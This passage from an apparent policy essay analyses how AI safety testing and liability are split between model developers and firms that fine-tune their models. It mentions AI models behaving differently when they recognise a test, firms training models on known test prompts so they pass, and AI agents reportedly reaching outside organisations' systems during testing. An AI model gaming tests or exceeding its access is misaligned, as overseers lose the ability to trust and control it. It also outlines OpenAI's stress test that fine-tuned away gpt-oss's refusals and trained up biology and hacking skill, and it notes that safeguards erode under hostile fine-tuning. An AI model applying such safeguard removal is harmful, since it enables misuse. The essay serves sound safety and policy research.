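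The rule for assigning blame is less convincing than the testing procedure. Zhang and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment suggests that a weakness may already exist in the original model and become visible only after a harmless-looking change. Comparing the two models would then lead to blaming the modifier, although the developer might have been better placed to find and fix the weakness. The original model may also pass only because the test was too small. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 answers, a test of 400 prompts will miss it about two-thirds of the time.

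### Testing foreseeable modifications before release

A developer can also modify its own model before release, in the ways it expects others to try. OpenAI did this in 2025 for gpt-oss, its family of models with downloadable weights. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI focused on the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, and assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

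The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They trained it for biology by teaching it to use a web browser and giving it specialist data, including laboratory procedures with mistakes inserted by another model. They trained it for cybersecurity on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

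The biology training raised the model's scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. It still scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on every internal biology test except one, where it led by one point. In tests with SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher on average than DeepSeek's R1, which was already available to download. The cybersecurity training made little difference. Without hints, none of the models could complete any of the simulated network attacks.

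According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach the "High" level in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

Testing under malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer deliberately tries to make its model dangerous, could save modifiers a lot of work. If the attempt fails, a company that trains the model on ordinary clinical notes has little reason to repeat the biology tests. Only the developer can act on a bad result by withholding the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) both call for this kind of testing.

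Few developers seem to carry out full validation of modified models. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote that gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of with published results of this kind. Much of their survey appears to describe models from 2025, so later releases may have changed that. Wallace and colleagues do not report what their tests cost. Smaller developers probably can't run such tests, which require specialist data and strong training software, though many smaller models pose less risk.

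Even for gpt-oss, a real attacker might do better than Wallace and colleagues, who had relatively little training data and used simple agent software. They also warn against relying on comparisons with models that are already public, because a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could still reach a high level of risk.

A developer also cannot test every possible modification. Casper and colleagues list ways to alter a model besides fine-tuning, such as merging it with another or removing some of its weights, and say that testing every attack would take too much computing. Fine-tuning alone can vary in its data, length and learning rate. In independent tests, the best methods for making safeguards tamper-resistant have resisted only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or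 motivation to remove safeguards, but a determined attacker needs to succeed only once and can then share the result.

A developer also cannot take back weights it has released. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and that the model encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for copies of gpt-oss that people had already downloaded, and Casper and colleagues put downloads at more than 3 million a month. They suggest releasing models in stages, so that a developer could first offer fine-tuning on its own service, watch what customers do with it, and then decide whether to release the weights.

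Worst-case tests may also start to show that a modified version of a model would be dangerous. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by 6 to 12 months, and OpenAI already puts GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. If open models reach that level, developers will face the harder question of what to do about such a result.

OpenAI's tests covered deliberate misuse and did not address a hospital's ordinary concerns. A developer could use the same approach for harmless modifications by fine-tuning its model on typical medical, legal and programming data and publishing how its refusals changed. *SafeTune* did this for four small models with only 16 training runs. The results would not predict exactly how a particular customer's data would affect the model, but a notes company could learn about likely problems from them, much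 as a laboratory learns about interfering substances from a package insert.

### Recital 109 and changes that spread

Recital 109 of the AI Act seems to protect modifiers from having to validate a whole model. It says that when someone modifies or fine-tunes a general-purpose model, the provider's obligations should be "limited to that modification or fine-tuning", for example to adding information about the changes, including new sources of training data, to the existing documentation. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they don't create duties by themselves.

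Hacker and Holweg see two possible readings of Recital 109. It might apply only when the original developer modifies its own model, or it might apply to anyone whose modification makes them a provider. They prefer the second because the original developer often doesn't know how its customers have changed the model. Under the first reading, a company could fine-tune a powerful model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the result. They add that only the EU's highest court can settle the question.

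Even on their reading, it is unclear what the limit covers. It could mean that the notes company only has to describe what it did, such as which notes it used and how it trained on them. That works for documentation, since the company can't be expected to describe the original training data, but it works badly for safety testing. The company would record that it had used 100 million tokens of clinical notes, and nobody would have to check whether the model had become more willing to explain how to make illegal drugs.

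The limit could instead cover all the effects of the modification. This makes more sense for safety and fits Hacker and Holweg's approach, which is based on whether a change has increased any relevant risk. But fine-tuning can affect behaviour on any subject, so the company would have to test broadly to find out how far the effects extend, and the recital would save it little work beyond paperwork.

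Product liability raises the same difficulty. Hacker and Holweg explain that under the EU's revised rules, a company that substantially modifies a product is not liable for a defect outside the part it altered. An engineer can often identify the altered part of a machine, but a fine-tuned model may have no separate altered part, because the same weights help produce both the summaries and the answers about drugs.

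US laboratory rules suggest a workable compromise between repeating the developer's entire evaluation and assuming that its results still hold. A laboratory that has modified a test can keep the manufacturer's lower limit of measurement if it shows that the change has not affected that limit. Similarly, a modifier could run a short comparison of the original and modified models, rely on the developer's safety results where the comparison supported them, and investigate further only where the models differed. This comparison could still miss rare or unexpected changes.

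### Whether small firms can afford it

Williams and colleagues warn that regulation often burdens small companies most. A firm with three employees needs about as many test prompts as a firm with 3,000 but has less revenue to pay for them. If full validation costs too much, the small firm may give up a useful product, or release it without disclosing that it changed the model.

Shared test suites would remove much of this work. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers should provide or recommend benchmarks for testing modified models. If a good set of prompts with a reliable grader takes 1,000 hours to build and 200 companies use it, that comes to 5 hours per company. Sharing would also help with the lack of benchmarks that most of Gao and colleagues' respondents reported. But companies could train their models to pass tests they have seen, so someone independent should keep part of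 the suite private.

Hacker and Holweg propose a simpler route for small firms that mainly customise existing models. These firms would follow recognised codes of conduct, fill in standard documentation and carry out "consequence scanning", a structured review of how a product might affect everyone involved. They would still be fully liable for any harm they caused.

A review of this kind takes little effort and would probably catch obvious problems, such as training data full of hate speech. It would be less useful for catching the unexpected effects that make fine-tuning risky. Nothing about the medical consultations in the *SafeTune* experiment would have led a reviewer to expect more answers about making illegal substances. A small firm would make better use of its time by running a few hundred harmful requests through both the original and modified models than by filling out a longer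 form. With a shared test suite, this might take an engineer a day or two.

Outside testers could do the work that a small firm cannot, but the best-known groups now mostly serve developers. In November 2026, OpenAI brought in four evaluators, who are studying its own models and safeguards, not those of its customers. Williams and colleagues also fear that if many more companies have to produce safety cases, there will be too few experts to write them and regulators will have less time to read each one.

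This shortage matters less if the experts do only the work that needs them. Biologists and security specialists could concentrate on the original models and on modifications that involve dangerous subjects. For a notes tool, an outside laboratory could run a standard set of private prompts on the original and fine-tuned versions for a fixed fee. The software company would still have to pay doctors to read the summaries, which is likely to be its largest cost and is the part of the work it most needs to do.

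## How a duty on one party changes the other's effort

How much a modifier has to test depends partly on what the developer did before supplying the model. If the law makes modifiers responsible for safety, developers may do less. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study this problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will do. They find that a weak rule that applies only to modifiers can make products less safe than no rule at all.

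The paper has since appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Laufer explains it in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, published in Fast Company Middle East, using the example of a company that builds software to summarise doctors' notes. He compares regulating only that company to a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers, who could then relax their own checks.

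### A worked example

The developer moves first and brings the model to safety level b0. The modifier sees b0 and raises safety to b1. Customers pay more for a safer product, so it brings in revenue of r × b1. The developer receives a share d of this, and the modifier receives the rest. Each company pays for its own safety work, and doing twice as much costs four times as much:

developer's profit = d·r·b1 − c0·b0²

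modifier's profit = (1 − d)·r·b1 − c1·(b1 − b0)²

The numbers c0 and c1 set how expensive the work is for each company. If either company walks away, both earn nothing. A regulator can set a minimum, or floor, for b0, b1 or both.

If the companies split the revenue equally (d = 0.5), r = 2, and c0 = c1 = 1, each company receives b1 and pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds.

With no rule, the modifier chooses b1 to maximise b1 − (b1 − b0)². Each extra unit of safety earns it 1, while the marginal cost is 2(b1 − b0), so it stops once it has added 0.5. It adds this amount whatever level of b0 the developer has chosen. The developer therefore expects b1 to be b0 + 0.5 and maximises b0 + 0.5 − b0², which gives b0 = 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each company earns 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

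Now suppose the regulator requires the modifier to reach 0.8, which is less than the 1.0 the product already reaches. If the developer does no safety work, the modifier has to supply all 0.8. It then earns 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16, which is still better than walking away. The developer earns 0.8, more than the 0.75 it had before. A small effort by the developer would be wasted, since any b0 up to 0.3 would still leave the product at 0.8. The developer therefore drops its effort to zero, and final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.8.

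Finally, suppose the developer must reach 0.55 and the modifier 1.1. If the developer stops at 0.55, the modifier would like to stop at 1.05 but must continue to 1.1. Each company adds 0.55 and earns 1.1 − 0.3025 = 0.7975. The developer has no reason to exceed its floor, because the first bit of extra work would save the modifier money without making the final product safer. Both companies earn more than without a rule, and the product is safer.

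The two companies could not reach this result with an informal promise. Once the developer had done its 0.55, the modifier could add only 0.5 and earn 0.80 instead of 0.7975. The developer would then earn 0.7475, less than if it had never agreed. It can foresee this, so it goes back to 0.5. Laufer and colleagues call a rule for both companies a "commitment device" because each can do more knowing that the other must too.

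The same formulas give the results of other rules:

| Floor | Developer's level (b0) | Final safety (b1) | Developer earns | Modifier earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 on the modifier | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 1.2 on the modifier | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.8 on the developer | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.66 | 1.05 |
| 0.55 on the developer, 1.1 on the modifier | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.7975 | 0.7975 |
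| 1.0 on the developer, 2.0 on the modifier | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A floor on the modifier alone backfires only between 0.75 and 1.0. Below 0.75, the developer earns more by not changing what it does. Above 1.0, the product becomes safer, but the developer does just enough to keep the modifier in the deal and takes all the profit. Above 4, at least one company would lose money however they split the work, so there is no product.

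US laboratory rules for cleared tests resemble a floor on both sides, since the manufacturer and the laboratory each have to test.

### When a weak rule backfires

The result holds beyond this example. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak floor on the modifier (one below the safety level the companies would have reached anyway) will backfire whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue. The range of floors that backfire is wider when the developer takes a larger share.

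In the model, a floor on the developer alone never lowers safety, but floors on both companies can if the developer's is too low. With floors of 0.1 for the developer and 0.8 for the deployer in the example, the developer would do only 0.1 and earn 0.79, so safety would again fall to 0.8. If the developer's floor were 0.25, doing the minimum would earn it only 0.7375, so it would keep its effort at 0.5. A very small duty on developers may therefore achieve nothing.

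The example also keeps the revenue share fixed, but real companies could renegotiate it after a new rule. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 combinations of floors and revenue shares, and some floors backfired under each of the three bargaining methods they tried. In a case they work out by hand, safety without a rule is 0.50, and the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 on the modifier. The developer's share rises from 50% to about 88%, which leaves the modifier with almost no profit. Safety falls only to 0.49, so the rule's main effect is to shift money from the modifier to the developer.

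A fuller version of the model lets both companies invest in performance as well as safety. Suppose that a amount of performance work and b amount of safety work together cost cp·a² + 2k·a·b + cs·b², where k measures how much more expensive each kind of work makes the other. Let rp and rs be the revenue from each unit of performance and safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the modifier backfires if, for both companies:

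k < the smallest of √(cp·cs), cp·rs/rp and cs·rp/rs

Under this condition, both companies would do some safety work even without a rule. If the market rewarded only performance, safety would start at zero and could not fall. Safety floors on both companies can still raise safety and both companies' profits, as long as k is also not too far below zero. When k is far below zero, safety and performance work make each other much cheaper, and the companies may already be doing so much that a further duty would not be profitable.

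In one set of simulations where only the modifier had to meet a minimum safety standard, the developer worked only on performance and left safety to the modifier. A developer could plausibly assign its staff this way if it believed the law would hold only its customers accountable.

### Tests that one company cannot do for another

In the model, safety is a single number, and the modifier can make up for anything the developer leaves out. Much evaluation work doesn't allow this kind of substitution. For example, a notes company can't make up for a missing biology test by having doctors read more summaries.

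Suppose we change the example so that the developer and modifier do separate kinds of testing, and the product is only as safe as the weaker of the two. Each company's payoff is still the final safety level minus the square of its own effort. With no rule, both choose an effort of 0.5. If the regulator then requires 0.6 from the modifier, the developer has no reason to cut back, because the modifier's testing cannot replace its own. But safety stays at 0.5 because the rule doesn't cover the developer, whose effort is now the lower of the two, and the modifier pays for extra testing that helps nobody.

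Free-riding is more plausible where the two companies' tests overlap. For example, both can measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. A developer might run fewer of these tests if it knew every customer had to run them. Even then, the modifier could struggle to fix the problems it found, especially without access to the weights.

Laufer and colleagues also assume in their model that a modifier can only add safety. They acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning can undo earlier safety work, as it often did in the *SafeTune* experiments, but leave this for later research. A developer that expects customers to undo part of its safety work has less to gain from doing it, unless the developer is also responsible for the modified versions.

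Another assumption is that the modifier knows how safe the supplied model is before it decides what to add, but it often needs an evaluation to find that out. The single safety number doesn't capture what customers lose when a developer tests less. Less testing may leave the model itself unchanged but make every customer's job harder, because they no longer know where to look for faults.

### Floors that a regulator cannot measure

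Laufer and colleagues assume that a regulator can see whether each company has met its minimum safety standard and will penalise it heavily if it hasn't. This may be hard to see for AI models, because experts disagree about how to measure safety and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

In the worked example, with floors of 0.55 and 1.1, the modifier gains only 0.0025 by cheating. If the regulator catches one cheat in ten, a fine of just over 0.025 is enough to deter it. With floors of 1.0 and 2.0, the modifier gains 0.25 by stopping at 1.5, so at the same detection rate the fine would have to exceed 2.5, two and a half times its whole profit from complying. High floors therefore need either better inspection or fines that a small company might be unable to pay.

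Companies will also concentrate on whatever the regulator can count. A rule that required a model to pass a test of 400 refusal prompts would be easy to enforce, but a company could meet it by training the model on similar prompts, which might not make the model behave better elsewhere.

### Many customers and several suppliers

In practice, a developer sells to many companies, and a rule that covers only some of them could make the others' products less safe. Suppose three modifiers make products for hospitals, law firms and banks, each with the same costs and revenue share as before. Safety work on the base model earns the developer money from all three products, so with no rule it does 1.5 and every product reaches 2.0. If a regulator sets a floor of 1.9 for the medical product only, the developer earns the most by cutting its work to 1.0. The medical product then falls to 1.9, and the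 two unregulated products fall to 1.5.

The developer's cutback shrinks as a share of its effort as it gains customers. If there were ten such modifiers and only one faced a floor, the developer would reduce its effort by at most a tenth. A developer with thousands of customers would hardly change its general testing because of one rule about clinical notes. A rule covering most of its customers would be more worrying.

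*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The firms lose money when the chatbot makes a mistake, and each negotiates a fee with the developer. In this model, a weak minimum safety requirement on the firms has no effect. A stricter requirement on the firms, or a requirement on the developer, never reduces safety, although a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market or lead firms not to use the developer's AI.

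The two papers differ mainly in how a customer responds to a poor base model. In Tsoy's version, each customer aims for a certain total level of safety and does whatever work the developer leaves undone. The developer can already leave work to its customers, so a weak rule gives it no new opportunity to do so. In the worked example above, the modifier adds 0.5 however little the developer has done, and only a legal floor can make it compensate for the developer's shortfall.

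Few of the people Gao and colleagues interviewed mentioned studying the model they were building on, which gives some reason to doubt that firms make up the difference. A company is unlikely to correct a shortfall it hasn't looked for. However, the sample is small, and the interviews did not cover how companies respond to a new law.

Tsoy also finds reasons for developers to do too little safety work when no rule requires it. A developer's safety work benefits every customer, but the developer recovers only part of that benefit in fees. Developers do more safety work when they charge a subscription than when they charge by the amount of text processed. But competition generally leads firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

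Like Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy adds up the safety work of different companies and assumes perfect enforcement. Tsoy's paper covers errors such as unqualified legal advice and excludes catastrophic risks.

Neither paper tests its predictions on real companies. Laufer and colleagues say that assessing every possible approach empirically is prohibitive, and Laufer stresses that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. Researchers could compare what developers test before and after December 2027, when the EU's high-risk rules are due to apply to many of their customers. The comparison would be most informative for smaller models, whose developers have few testing duties under the AI Act. A small model inside a high-risk hospital product is therefore closest to the case where Laufer and colleagues predict trouble.

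### Dividing the work by contract

Companies can also divide testing between themselves. In its model card for Llama 4, for instance, Meta tells companies to test and tune the model for safety in their own applications before they deploy it. This is sensible, because Meta cannot know every use. But the card sets no standard for the testing, and Meta has little way to check whether anyone who downloads the weights has done it.

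A binding contract could in principle achieve as much as floors on both companies. In the worked example, the developer and modifier would both gain by signing a contract to add 0.55 each, with a penalty for falling short. Laufer and colleagues note that their floors can be read as a more complex contract than simple revenue sharing. But each company would need a way to check the other's work, and a small firm that buys a model on standard terms has little power to negotiate such a contract.

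The larger problem, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, is that a contract can divide a loss between developer and deployer but gives nothing to the person harmed, who never signed it. A software company could agree to repay a hospital for the cost of a bad summary, and the patient would still have to find someone to sue. If the patient has little chance of winning, both the software company and the hospital can save money by testing less.

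### Liability for harm

Liability makes a company pay when its product causes harm, which gives it a reason to prevent the harm without a regulator having to specify each test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies a standard principle from the economics of accident law that responsibility should lie with whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. If several parties could each reduce it, exempting any of them from liability encourages that party to do too little.

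*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument about deployers. Each deployer pays the full cost of its own checking, but other companies benefit from the resulting tools and knowledge, and the deployer may bear only a fraction of any harm. Suppose another round of testing costs $20,000 and prevents an expected $50,000 of harm. A company that would have to pay for only 30% of that harm saves $15,000 by testing, so it skips the test even though the total benefit exceeds the cost.

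*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes that nobody in the chain has a complete picture of the system, which often makes it hard to tell who could have prevented a fault most cheaply. Liability can also fall on the person with the least control. For example, a doctor who approves a summary may be liable for an omission caused by faulty retrieval software, while the company that designed the software is not.

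According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for the AI summaries in its search results and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. Google both built the model and ran the service, so the case doesn't settle how to divide liability between separate companies. But it suggests that a supplier cannot always escape responsibility by telling people to verify its product's output.

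*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective software and components. An injured person could therefore have a claim against the developer of a faulty model inside someone else's product. The paper argues that each company should answer for the layers of a system it controls. By that reasoning, a contract that names a hospital as the owner of a notes tool would not make the hospital responsible for the underlying model's weights.

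The Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. For claims based on fault, it would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Both rules would have helped a patient who had no access to the developer's or modifier's test results.

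Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that several members of the European Parliament want new legislation. They argue that recent incidents, in which companies' AI agents reportedly gained access to outside organisations during testing, exposed gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, maintains that the AI Act is enough to address the risks from autonomous agents. These incidents are a problem for any scheme that places the main duty on deployers, because a model still in testing may not have a deployer.

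### The argument over strict liability

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it was careful and meant no harm. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a person who keeps a tiger and is responsible for anyone it hurts, whatever precautions they took. Kahn links the idea's growing popularity to a series of incidents with AI agents and to increasingly urgent warnings from AI companies.

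Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that US courts already have a suitable doctrine, the one for activities that remain dangerous however carefully they are done. Porcaro thinks advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. He cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for a breach of Hugging Face's systems. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim would have to show what OpenAI should have done differently, and most of the evidence would be inside the company. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) adds that it is fairer for the companies seeking vast revenues to carry the risk than for society to do so.

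Strict liability would also change what companies gain from testing. In a negligence case, having many test results can help a company show that it took reasonable care, even if the tests were poor. Under strict liability, a test saves the company money only if it reduces harm. The company also gains nothing by avoiding tests that might reveal a fault, since it is liable whether or not it knew about the fault.

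Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could hold back open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The first concern is serious for the worst risks, because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. A three-person company that modifies AI models could go bankrupt over a much smaller claim. Compulsory insurance would help with ordinary harm, but insurers would need a way to judge which companies test well.

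The effect on open models depends on who is liable for harm caused by people who modify them. If a developer were liable for all harm that others caused with its published weights, it might stop publishing them, since it can neither monitor those users nor charge them for the risk. If it were not liable at all, it would have less reason to do the kind of worst-case testing that OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. A law could make the developer liable only for harm from modifications it should have foreseen, but courts would then have to decide what was foreseeable, which brings back some of the difficulty of proving fault.

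Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties are seeking civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models when people misuse the models. If both were liable, neither could safely ignore the risk. But criminal penalties could deter a hospital from using a helpful tool unless the law made clear what checks the hospital had to carry out.

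The companies might also shift liability between themselves through prices. Tsoy finds that a version of the model in which the developer is liable for accidents behaves much like the original, in which customers are liable. This is reassuring when firms can negotiate over ordinary errors, but less so for dangerous capabilities, where the modifier cannot do the missing tests at any price.

The worked example adds an unexpected result to Kahn's point about customers' markets. If one company built both the model and the notes tool, it would receive all the revenue from its safety work and have no other company to leave that work to. It would choose a safety level of 2.0, twice what the separate companies reach without a rule. However, hospitals would have fewer suppliers, and the example assumes that they can recognise a safer product and will pay more for it.
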